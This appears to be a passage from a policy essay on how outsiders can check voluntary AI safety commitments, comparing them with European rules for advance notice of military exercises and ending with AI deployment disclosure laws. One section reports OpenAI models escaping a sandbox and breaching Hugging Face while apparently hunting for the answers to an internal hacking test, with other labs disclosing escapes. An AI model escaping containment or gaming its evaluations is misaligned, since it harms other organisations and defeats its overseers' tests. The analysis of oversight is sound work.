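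Some of what makes a government ready to sign, such as a real commitment to open markets, cannot be observed directly. Von Stein therefore estimated three equations together: one for which states sign, one for payment restrictions among signatories, and one for payment restrictions among the rest. Among signatories, she found that states that signed more readily than their circumstances predicted also restricted payments less than their circumstances predicted. Something unobserved was probably driving both, and the model is meant to remove its influence from the estimated effect of the treaty. With this correction, signing lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and by almost nothing after that. On these figures, selection accounts for between 31% and 95% of the effect that the ordinary method attributes to the treaty.

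Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both deter governments that do not intend to comply from joining and restrain those that join when they are later tempted to break it. They also found that von Stein's model includes a variable that is nonzero only for states that have already signed. The variable therefore predicts signing almost perfectly, which makes the model's estimates unreliable. When they reran the model without the correction for selection, the effect in the second year rose only from about 13 points to 16, so most of the difference between the two papers came from other choices, such as how to account for the passage of time.

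They then tried another method, matching between 42 and 47 signatories with countries that had not signed but had restricted payments equally often over the previous four years and were similar in many other ways. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. The margin of error is wide, from 4 to 43 points, and matching cannot correct for unmeasured differences. The reply seems to weaken von Stein's numbers more than her argument, since all three authors accept that the states that signed were unusual before they signed.

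Whichever side is right, a signature on Article VIII helped outsiders predict compliance, though much of the same information was already visible in the state's recent conduct. Von Stein's explanation is that the demands of joining deterred states that would not comply. A company can join a voluntary AI pledge without first changing anything, so its signature does much less to distinguish it from a company that intends to cheat. Investors are also less likely to enforce such a pledge, because they can see a currency restriction immediately but may never see a skipped safety test. Article VIII is a favourable case even among treaties, since a review of 224 studies found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects.

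### High compliance with easy promises

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that even perfect compliance may mean very little. They were answering scholars who had noticed that states mostly keep their treaties without much enforcement and concluded that enforcement was largely unnecessary. They compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no increase after the board cuts rehearsals by 75%, and decides that rehearsals are useless. The orchestras may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to write, and they avoid writing ones they expect to break.

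A deep treaty is one that requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. Deep treaties need more enforcement because, as a treaty gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In one worked example, two states start with tariffs of 100%. A threat to suspend the deal for two periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even a threat to suspend it forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

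The evidence here comes mainly from arms control and environmental agreements. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. Most of the early cuts in chemicals that damage the ozone layer came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. The Washington Naval Treaty, which took effect in 1923, required far more, and its members broke it repeatedly. It allowed converted aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American ones weighed nearly 36,000.

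The argument's weak point is that nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty. Downs and colleagues also admit that their measure of depth is crude, and that several arms treaties from the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without providing for enforcement. They doubt that these treaties count against the argument, because the Soviet system was collapsing. The argument is still useful to outsiders, who can ask how much a company would have to change to keep an AI pledge.

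### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taking the wording from the White House text, and searched what the companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence of each. Two team members independently scored each company on each indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

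The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The results for particular promises varied even more:

| What the companies promised | Result | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| To report what their models can do | 16 of 16 companies | Companies have a commercial reason to do this anyway |
| To mark or trace AI-made sound and images | 92% on average | Many companies make no such models and passed automatically; the eight that do averaged 84% |
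| To reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average | Eight companies scored zero |
| To protect model weights | 17% on average | Eleven companies scored zero |
| To share information with governments | 2 of 16 companies | OpenAI and Anthropic, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute |

(The paper also gives 22.9% for the protection of weights, but only 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies.)

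This looks much like the pattern Downs and his co-authors would expect. Companies complied fully where the promise required nothing new and scored low where it required expensive or awkward work. The fit isn't perfect, because no company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, which would have been fairly cheap.

The companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already suited the commitments better. Company size may also explain the gap, since the first group contained most of the largest developers, and Inflection, a smaller company in that group, scored only 37%. The study didn't score companies that never signed, or any company before it signed, so it cannot show whether signing changed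 anything.

### Documents and conduct

Wang and colleagues measured whether a company had published evidence of keeping its promises, not whether it had kept them. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and acknowledge that a company might comply without publishing anything. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. The score for protecting model weights is probably the least reliable guide to conduct, because a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it. Still, each of the three security points went to at least one company, so the others could probably disclose a little more without helping thieves.

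Documents can also make a company look better than it is. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The scorers credited a constructive step even when the company was also doing something that worked against it. This made the scoring more consistent, but a full mark therefore shows only that the company did something relevant.

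The wording of the commitments also made scoring difficult. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of their judgements, compared with the roughly 50% expected if each had awarded the point at random about half the time, so a fair amount depended on interpretation. Two careful readers can look at the same document and disagree about whether a company has kept a promise to work on "advancing privacy".

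A low score on such a card is therefore a reason to ask the company for evidence, and a high score is a reason to check the evidence it has published. Neither score measures how safely the company behaves. The scores are also two years old and don't cover models released in 2025 and 2026.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised, among other things, to each publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy that sets out which risks a company considers intolerable and what it will do as its models approach them. Twenty companies eventually signed.

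Twelve signatories had published a framework by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025): Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. At the deadline, xAI had only a draft, which applied to future models. It promised a final version within three months and published one after about six.

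*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that the other eight had still published no framework in November 2025, and that the number of companies with one had not risen since May. By then, 60% of the companies that signed at Seoul had published a framework, but this overstates the signature's influence, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before they signed.

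All three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, were among the eight companies that published nothing. This is poor compliance with a promise that was easy to keep, but three companies are too few to draw a conclusion about Chinese developers, especially as the remaining five were from other countries. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, never signed. Shanghai AI Laboratory had not signed either, but it published a framework in July 2025 with the consultancy Concordia AI, so signing did not predict which Chinese organisations would publish.

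The frameworks vary in how much they promise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the twelve against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they think may be natural in such a young field. More important for an outsider, they found the commitments too vague for anyone to predict what a company would decide or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company can therefore meet the Seoul deadline by publishing a framework whose commitments nobody can check.

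### OpenAI's 20% pledge

A promise with a number in it looks much easier to check. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised that over the following four years the work would get 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The company disbanded the team less than a year later.

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) interviewed six people familiar with the team's work, who all said that it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but the sources said executives routinely turned down the team's requests. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote publicly when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". In 2026 Tech Brew relayed a New Yorker report that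 put the team's share at around 1–2%.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. A group of US senators then asked the company, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, whether it would honor the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its computing resources it was devoting to safety research. OpenAI replied in July 2024 that it was still upholding the pledge, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported. The company said the pledge had always covered safety work across the company rather than a single team.

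The original announcement gives this explanation some support, because OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also said the computing power was for aligning superintelligence, a much narrower purpose than AI safety in general. If any safety work counts, OpenAI can meet the target by relabelling what it already does.

The number was less precise than it looked for other reasons too. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth. Under the last schedule, a share of 1–2% in the first year was consistent with the pledge, and nobody can call the pledge broken before July 2027. The 20% was also a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its computing power has since grown tenfold, the whole amount promised for four years equals 2% of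 one year's current supply.

The insiders' accounts are fairly strong evidence that the team did not get what its members thought OpenAI had promised. But we can't tell from them whether OpenAI broke the promise as written, because OpenAI never set the schedule or defined what counted as safety work. To judge this, an outsider would need both, along with records of which projects used the computers.

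This case also shows a limit of the White House scorecard. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point for advancing AI safety research, using evidence up to December 2024, seven months after the company disbanded its Superalignment team. OpenAI had published safety research, so the point was fair under the scorecard's rules. But readers who took OpenAI's total, the highest among 16 companies, as evidence that it keeps its promises would have missed the best-documented doubt about one of those promises.

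A more recent 20% figure is easy to confuse with the pledge. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes a system that OpenAI introduced in 2026 to monitor its riskiest work. The system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. This is real spending on safety, but it could be a large or tiny part of OpenAI's total computing cost, depending on how much work the system covers.

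### Policies that companies can rewrite

A company that writes its own safety policy can change it. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tests models for severe risks. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly. It also removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks, saying its other policies could address that risk.

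Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In the third version, Anthropic no longer promises to pause regardless of what its rivals do. The new policy separates the measures Anthropic will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt, and adds a public roadmap and regular risk reports. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the world might end up less safe.

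Both companies may be right. The same reasoning led employees, in *Pacing the Frontier*, to call for a coordinated way to slow down. But rivals were already racing when the companies wrote their original policies, so the explanations also suggest that the earlier promises were weaker than they appeared. A public commitment does little to constrain a company that can amend it before having to act on it and then comply with the new version.

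Revisions can also make a policy stricter. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2025 revision that Google DeepMind said strengthened its framework. The revision added harmful manipulation to the risks the company tracks, a few months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own list. A company that drops a promise also does not necessarily behave worse afterward. Anthropic delayed a training run in November 2026, nine months after it gave up its commitment to pause.

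The Seoul commitments do little to prevent companies from loosening their risk thresholds. Signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds, but each company sets its own thresholds and can raise them while remaining in compliance.

Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, have promised to commission outside reviews of whether they follow their safety frameworks, as *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* notes. Such a review would provide better evidence than the company's own account. But to catch a company changing a rule to avoid breaking it, the reviewer would have to compare the current policy with earlier versions and find out whether the company was close to breaking the rule at the time.

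## Advance notice of military exercises in Europe

European states promised to announce military exercises in advance, under rules that could change only if every participant agreed. No state could rewrite them when they became inconvenient, as a company can with its own safety policy. A state with something to hide had to break the rules or find a way around their wording, and over fifty years states did both.

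The promise dates from the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. Its *Document on confidence-building measures and certain aspects of security and disarmament* explains that military activities can cause alarm when other states "lack clear and timely information" about them. A government might mistake an exercise for the start of an attack and respond with force.

In the autumn of 1983, NATO practised reinforcing Europe and then, in an exercise called Able Archer, rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. According to Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, the Soviet military feared a surprise attack. The unusual features included an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers in 170 flights under radio silence. Advance notice could have explained the airlift, but probably not Able Archer, which was a headquarters exercise with few troops in the field. A notification rule based on troop numbers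 misses activities that are alarming for other reasons.

Darilek's *East–West Confidence-Building* describes two harder aims that states took up later: making surprise attacks more difficult and stopping governments from using exercises to frighten their neighbours. Notice works best against misunderstanding, because a state with an innocent exercise wants others to understand it. But a state with a hostile plan can also send a notice, and critics of the Helsinki measures asked whether announcing an exercise, or even inviting observers to it, might be a clever prelude to an attack. Notice does little against intimidation, because a government that wants to frighten its neighbour wants the neighbour to know about the exercise.

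### How the rules tightened

Under the Helsinki rules, a state had to give 21 days' notice of a manoeuvre involving more than 25,000 troops. If it arranged the manoeuvre later than that, it had to give as much notice as it could. The notice had to include the manoeuvre's name and general purpose, the states taking part, the types and number of forces, the area and the approximate dates. Notice of smaller manoeuvres and other troop movements was optional. The Soviet Union had to announce only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its frontiers with other European participants, which left most of its territory exempt. Neither superpower was very enthusiastic about these measures. Darilek credits the measures to neutral and non-aligned states, which resented their exclusion from the arms talks between the two alliances.

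The *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986), negotiated through the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE), doubled the notice period, nearly halved the threshold for giving notice, and introduced a standard form. The host had to give the number of troops from each country, the number and type of divisions, the numbers of tanks, anti-tank missile launchers, artillery pieces and helicopters, and the expected number of aircraft sorties. It also had to define the area, with coordinates where appropriate, and give the dates and purpose of each phase.

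States also had to exchange calendars every November listing the exercises they planned to announce in the following year. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that a state could not hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops unless it announced the exercise at least a year ahead, or two years ahead for 75,000.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna Document, 2011 |
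|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Size at which notice is due | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
| Size at which the host must invite observers | None, as invitations were optional | 17,000 troops | 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
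| Soviet or Russian territory covered | Within 250 km of the European frontier | As far east as the Urals | As far east as the Urals |
| Yearly calendar | No | Yes | Yes |
| Exercises above 40,000 troops | No special rule | At least a year's notice | No more than one in three years |

(Landings from the sea and parachute assaults have lower thresholds. At Stockholm, notice of them was due from 3,000 troops.)

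States lowered the thresholds partly because armies were shrinking. Anthony notes in *Confidence- and security-building measures in Europe* that the original figures suited the Cold War, when very large exercises were routine. If no exercise reaches the threshold, states have no notices to give, even if they are all acting honestly.

### Notices without details

In 1980, two exercises in East Germany exceeded the Helsinki threshold for advance notice: a Soviet one with about 30,000 troops and a Warsaw Pact one, Brotherhood in Arms 80, with about 40,000. The other states received notice of both. But NATO's *Report on the Implementation of the Final Act of the CSCE* (1980) says that both notices were vague about the area and the units involved, and that the second did not give exact dates.

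The Soviet Union went further in September 1981 with Zapad-81, an exercise in the Baltic Sea and the adjacent military districts. The Solidarity trade union was then challenging Poland's communist government, and Darilek regards the Soviet exercises near the Polish border that year as an obvious attempt at intimidation. Moscow met the notice deadline by announcing Zapad-81 on 14 August, exactly 21 days before it began, but left out the number of troops and the types of units. According to NATO's *Report on the Implementation of the Final Act of the CSCE* (1981), Western diplomats asked two Moscow ministries for these details without success. In February 1982 the British government told Parliament that Soviet press reports suggested about 100,000 troops, four times the threshold.

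The omission violated the Final Act, which says a notice will include the number and types of forces. Secrecy is a weak explanation if Soviet newspapers could hint at the figure. Moscow may have wanted to keep Poland and NATO guessing during the exercise.

These accounts come from NATO, the opposing alliance, but it wrote both reports for its own members and kept them confidential, so it had little reason to exaggerate. The 1980 report also mentions that Hungary gave oral notice one day before a joint Hungarian-Soviet exercise involving 18,000 troops, although it owed no notice for an exercise of that size.

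The Soviet Union's notice of Zapad-81 was almost useless as evidence because it gave no troop number. A state preparing an attack could have sent the same notice without risk of being proved wrong. If the Soviet Union had announced 100,000 troops and satellites had then found 200,000, other governments would have known the notice was false. The standard form agreed at Stockholm fixed this by requiring figures that other states could compare with what they saw.

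### Western reluctance

American officials looked for a way to avoid the Helsinki rules almost as soon as the United States accepted them. Declassified cables published by Unredacted show State and Defense Department advisers proposing to call Reforger, a recurring exercise in which American troops moved to Europe, a "military movement" rather than a "maneuver". Notice of movements was optional, so the United States would not have had to tell the Soviet Union about the exercise in advance.

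In 1977 a State Department background paper described the Soviets' "vigorous approach" to giving notice of military exercises, which NATO was not matching. The department seems to have believed that Moscow only wanted leverage at an upcoming review meeting in Belgrade. It may have been right, because four years later Moscow's notice for the Zapad-81 exercise was not candid. Sending many notices while relations were good did not show that a state would send a candid one when it could gain from silence.

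According to the blog, the United States probably did not announce its 1983 exercises either. This is an inference made without cables from that year, and the documents show only what officials planned in the 1970s. The Stockholm rules closed this gap by requiring notice when 13,000 troops moved into Europe to join a large exercise or to assemble there.

### Splitting an exercise

Once a notice had to be specific, a state that disliked giving details had a stronger reason to keep its exercises below the threshold. The rules count the troops who take part in the same activity under a "single operational command". Suppose a state wants to train 36,000 troops under the Vienna Document's current thresholds:

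| How the troops train | Troops in each exercise | Must the state give notice? | Must it invite observers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exercise | 36,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Three exercises | 12,000 | Yes | No |
| Four exercises | 9,000 | Yes | No |
| Five exercises | 7,200 | No | No |

A state must give advance notice of an exercise involving 9,000 or more troops. If it divides 36,000 troops equally among three or four exercises, it must give notice of each, so other states at least learn that 36,000 troops will be training. If it divides them equally among five, each exercise has only 7,200 troops and requires no notice, so other states may learn nothing.

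The separate limits on equipment make splitting harder for heavily armed forces. If the 36,000 troops had 1,300 tanks, each of the five exercises would involve 260. That is enough to require notice, so the planners would need a sixth exercise to avoid it. Having several thresholds helps because an organiser can shrink one number fairly easily, but shrinking all of them starts to spoil the training.

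Splitting a large exercise into five smaller ones without giving notice violates the rules if one headquarters directs all five under a single plan, because they are then one exercise. If the five have independent headquarters, the state has circumvented the rules without breaking them. Satellites can count tanks but can't easily show who is in command. On the CSCE form, states describe how an exercise relates to other notifiable ones, which would help to expose three linked exercises of 12,000 troops, but exercises of 7,200 are too small to require the form.

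According to Davis in *The Russia–Ukraine War and conventional arms control in Europe*, NATO members accused Russia, in the years before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, of splitting large exercises into a mix of regular and unannounced ones, each with fewer than 13,000 troops. The European Leadership Network's *Not so quiet on the Western Front* (2025) describes a similar division over time. Preparation for a Zapad exercise begins in the spring as part of other exercises, units deploy over the summer, often during supposed surprise readiness checks, and only the peak in September carries the Zapad name. The parts clearly served one plan, though this does not prove that one headquarters commanded them all.

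### Snap exercises

Armies sometimes test how troops respond to an unexpected order, and six weeks' public notice would make the test useless. The Stockholm rules therefore made an exception for exercises "carried out without advance notice to the troops involved". The state has to inform the others only when those troops begin. Under the Vienna Document, it also doesn't have to invite observers if such an exercise lasts less than 72 hours.

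The exemption applies when the soldiers taking part have no advance warning, even if their government does. A general staff can plan a snap exercise for months and choose its date and location without having to notify anyone until the troops start to move. Darilek pointed out that states could still stage large exercises of this kind "with impunity during a crisis".

Russia began to use the exemption heavily in 2013. Anthony counts six large snap exercises that year, including the largest in two decades, and five more in 2014. Russian officials said they had to test military reforms begun after 2008, which were meant to produce smaller forces that could react faster. This explanation is at least partly plausible, since NATO also planned short-notice exercises from September 2014 to test a new rapid-reaction force.

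Russia appears to have used the February 2014 exercise to position forces that later took part in the operation in Crimea, and as a "smokescreen" for moving special forces and airborne troops there. Anthony takes this account from a study by the military analyst Anton Lavrov. Russia had held six snap exercises the year before without attacking anyone, so another could pass for routine.

The Stockholm negotiators had hoped to put an attacker in what Darilek calls a double bind. The attacker could comply with the notice rule and risk exposing its preparations, or refuse and lose the advantage of surprise. The snap exemption lets an attacker avoid this bind, because it can comply by sending a message as its troops set off, when the message is of very little use to the neighbour.

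### Just under 13,000

Russia and Belarus announced that about 12,700 troops would take part in Zapad-2017. With 300 more, they would have had to invite observers from every participating state. Western officials estimated that the true number was somewhere between about 60,000 and more than 100,000.

Part of the gap may come from what each side counted. If Russia left out troops training at the same time under other commands, its figure could have been correct under the rules and still useless for judging how many soldiers were on the move. An outsider who had only the notice could not tell whether the number was false or Russia had counted only some of the troops.

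One figure slightly below a threshold proves little, because some honest exercises will happen to fall there, but a long series of them is much better evidence. RUSI, a British defence institute, describes keeping official numbers below 13,000 as a long-standing Russian practice. *The Future of the Vienna Document* (Shakirov, 2019) reports that, according to NATO officials, Russia has not held a single exercise above the threshold since 1991. If they are right, a country that regularly trains tens of thousands of troops had gone 28 years without putting 13,000 of them under a single command in the area the rules cover. That would mean it was either organising its exercises to stay below the threshold or misreporting them.

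Shakirov, in a paper published by the Moscow-based PIR Center, answers that the snap checks and the smaller exercises both comply with Russia's formal commitments. He doesn't dismiss the Western concerns, though, and suggests that Russia could make its snap exercises more transparent and hold one large exercise with full observation, ideally in return for similar gestures from the West.

Russia could also avoid giving advance notice by holding an exercise further east. Parts of Vostok-2014, a very large exercise in the Russian Far East, took place outside the area the Vienna Document covers, so the document's thresholds did not apply to those parts.

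### Russia's complaints about NATO

Russia complained mostly about what NATO was doing near its borders, rather than about NATO's failure to announce it. In 2014 each side accused the other of using exercises to intimidate. In 2025 Belarus objected to Poland's Iron Defender-25, an exercise with more than 30,000 troops, and claimed it contributed to "further militarization". Perfect notice would not have satisfied Russia or Belarus, because the exercises would still have gone ahead.

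Russia has a stronger case when it complains about what the rules leave out. The rules cover ground troops and mostly treat ships and aircraft as additions to a ground exercise. Russia proposed naval measures in the 1990s. Shakirov recommends that it propose them again and also ask for information about forces that rotate through other countries and for inspections of American missile-defence bases in Europe. These gaps presumably benefit NATO, much as the exemption for snap exercises benefits Russia.

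The Vienna Document was due for its five-yearly reissue in November 2016, but the participants failed to reach the necessary consensus. Western states wanted stricter rules to deal with Russian exercises. Russia argued that the document could not be improved separately from NATO's policy towards Russia and the wider problems of arms control. This position was coherent, but it left in place the exemptions that Russia was using. Russia had been less reluctant in 2012, when, according to Shakirov, it initiated a decision on giving notice of major exercises below the thresholds.

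### Zapad-2025 and the rules today

Russia has stopped implementing the Vienna Document altogether since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the European Leadership Network reports. Belarus still applies it, although in February 2022, just before the invasion, it said that Allied Resolve, a joint exercise with Russia, was below the reporting threshold.

The two countries therefore followed different rules during Zapad-2025, whose active phase ran from 12 to 16 September. A Belarusian general said Belarus had notified all participating states and invited observers. Two Americans attended, and Meduza's *Putin in uniform, U.S. observers, and Z-bloggers' reactions* (2025) relays a report that they had "the best places" on the viewing platform. Belarus did not have to take either step if its figures were right. It had planned for 13,000 troops on its territory, and said in May that it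 would cut the number by almost half. iSANS's *Zapad-2025 joint strategic drills in Belarus* puts the final number there at up to 7,000, of whom about 1,000 were Russian.

On the last day, Vladimir Putin visited a training ground in Russia and announced a much larger total. Xinhua's *Putin says 100,000 troops participate in Russia-Belarus military drills* (2025) quotes him as saying that 100,000 troops took part at 41 training grounds, with about 10,000 weapons and pieces of equipment. PISM's *Zapad 2025*, a Polish analysis, treats his figure as proof that Russia and Belarus had deliberately understated the numbers beforehand. But VSD, a Lithuanian intelligence service, estimates that no more than 30,000 troops took part, and thinks it highly likely that Putin exaggerated to deter Russia's opponents and display its power.

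The Lithuanian account is more convincing. Lithuania borders both Russia and Belarus and has no obvious reason to play down a Russian exercise, and much of Russia's army was fighting in Ukraine. PISM's comparison is also flawed, because Belarus's figure covered only its own territory. But nobody has published a count that would settle the question. The Arms Control Association's *Belarus, Russia Practice Nuclear Operations* notes that a Lithuanian vice-minister had already given the figure of 30,000 in mid-August, a month before the exercise peaked, so that forecast may have influenced the later estimate.

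Even on the lower estimate, Russia would probably have had to notify the other states and invite observers if it had still been applying the rules. The European Leadership Network cites a Lithuanian forecast of 8,000 troops in Belarus, which leaves about 22,000 elsewhere. Those troops would have been well above both thresholds unless they trained under separate commands or outside the area the rules cover. Belarus was open about the smaller part of the exercise, but the larger part went unobserved. A visitor who saw only the Belarusian part could easily have been falsely reassured about the whole exercise.

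On 15 September a European Commission spokesperson called on both countries to comply fully with the Vienna Document. Ten days later, one of them told the OSCE, the successor to the CSCE, that there was "a ring of absurdity" to the criticism (OSCE, 2025). Its statement referred readers to the two defence ministries' websites for information on the outcome. But information released after an exercise gives a neighbour no warning, and the ministries could choose what to publish.

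Most European states still accept the Vienna Document, but Russia, whose exercises worry its neighbours most, does not apply it. Belarus has proposed a regional agreement to exchange information and allow mutual inspections within 80 kilometres of its borders. Its neighbours have been wary because Belarus depends heavily on Russia.

### What made a notice informative

Detail was the main thing that made a notice hard to fake, because other governments could compare coordinates, dates and numbers of tanks with their satellite photographs. States without satellites relied more on the notice itself and on what their allies told them. Anthony observes that even states with satellites saw additional value in exchanging notices.

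Early notice helped too, because it constrains an attacker more than an honest state. An army that trains regularly already knows its plans for next year, but a government that wants to exploit a sudden crisis would have to list an exercise in November without knowing whether it would need one in March. The yearly calendar was therefore probably harder to fake than the notice given six weeks before an exercise, although a patient attacker could schedule an exercise every year and wait for an opportunity.

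Both advantages disappeared when a state could decide for itself whether it had to give notice. Outsiders can count tanks, so a threshold of 250 tanks leaves fairly little room for argument. But they cannot easily find out whether several exercises share a commander or whether the soldiers knew what was coming, and Russia's critics say it relied on these two conditions. Lowering the troop threshold from 13,000 to 9,000 mattered less, because a state could still avoid giving advance notice by dividing an exercise further or declaring it a surprise.

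## Advance notice of AI deployments

A developer that wants to keep quiet about a new AI model doesn't have to divide it into parts or call it a surprise, as armies did with exercises. It can use the model itself for months before any customer sees it. Whether a notification rule covers those months depends on what the rule means by "deployment", which can refer to any of four stages:

- **Internal use.** The developer's staff, or its other AI systems, use the model for research, coding or tests.
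- **Selected access.** Customers or partners chosen by the developer can use it.
- **General release.** Anyone can use the model through an app or website, but the weights stay on computers the developer controls.
- **Release of weights.** Anyone can download the model, copy it and modify it, and the developer cannot take it back.

A model may skip stages or stop at any of them. Some developers publish the weights on the day they announce a model, and some models are never released outside the company.

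### Models in use before release

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the OpenAI models that breached Hugging Face in July 2026 were apparently looking for the answers to an internal test of their hacking skills. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and another was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. Under a rule requiring notice only of public releases, OpenAI would not have had to disclose the unreleased model, even though the model had already harmed another company.

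A few weeks later, OpenAI said Astra, an upcoming model, had reached a critical threshold for carrying out cyberattacks by itself. The company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Outsiders learned about the pause only because OpenAI chose to announce it. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed escapes of their own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Other developers may have had none, or may not have disclosed them.

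A rule that requires notice only before general release would also miss access given to selected organisations, which can be wide. In June 2026 Anthropic extended Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme built around its model Claude Mythos Preview, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026).

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) avoids this second gap. It defines deploying a model as making it available to any third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, so giving one customer access is enough. Access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model doesn't count. A developer could stretch this exception by calling a commercial preview a test, but it would be hard to describe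 a customer who uses the model for ordinary work as an evaluator.

### What the current rules require

The main rules are the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, SB 53, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the duties below apply mostly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

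| Duty | Recipient | Timing | Content | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: model report | The European Commission's AI Office | By the day the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | Test results, safeguards, and the reasons for accepting the risks | At most a summary |
| SB 53: release report | Everyone | Before or at deployment | Release date, intended uses, summaries of risk assessments, and how far outside evaluators took part | The report, minus redactions |
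| SB 53: internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Nothing |
| RAISE Act: release report | Everyone | Before or at deployment | The same as in California | The report, minus redactions |
| RAISE Act: internal use | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts | The same as in California | Nothing |

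None of these duties requires a developer to tell the public about a model before the day it deploys the model.

The EU comes closest to advance notice, though the notice goes to a regulator. According to an official European Commission Q&A page, a developer must tell the Commission if it knows that a model it is working on will be among the most advanced. The safety chapter of the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also requires a developer to settle its safety framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, and to show the framework to the AI Office within five business days of settling it. But the framework covers the company's models in general, so a developer that already has one can presumably release its next model without sending anything new two weeks ahead.

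Two less prominent requirements in the Code resemble the yearly calendar of military exercises. In its framework, a developer must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached so far. In each model report, it must also outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how later versions may differ. These forecasts could warn the AI Office about a model long before its release, but they bind the developer only weakly because the Code treats information about future plans as subject to change.

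The Code also lets a developer deliver its full report up to 15 business days after putting a model on the market, if the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith. In the meantime, the developer must send an interim report that justifies its decision to release the model and describes any important change in the wider risks. The interim report does not have to include documented test results or outside evaluators' reports. The regulator may therefore have the company's argument without most of the evidence for up to three weeks while customers are already using the model.

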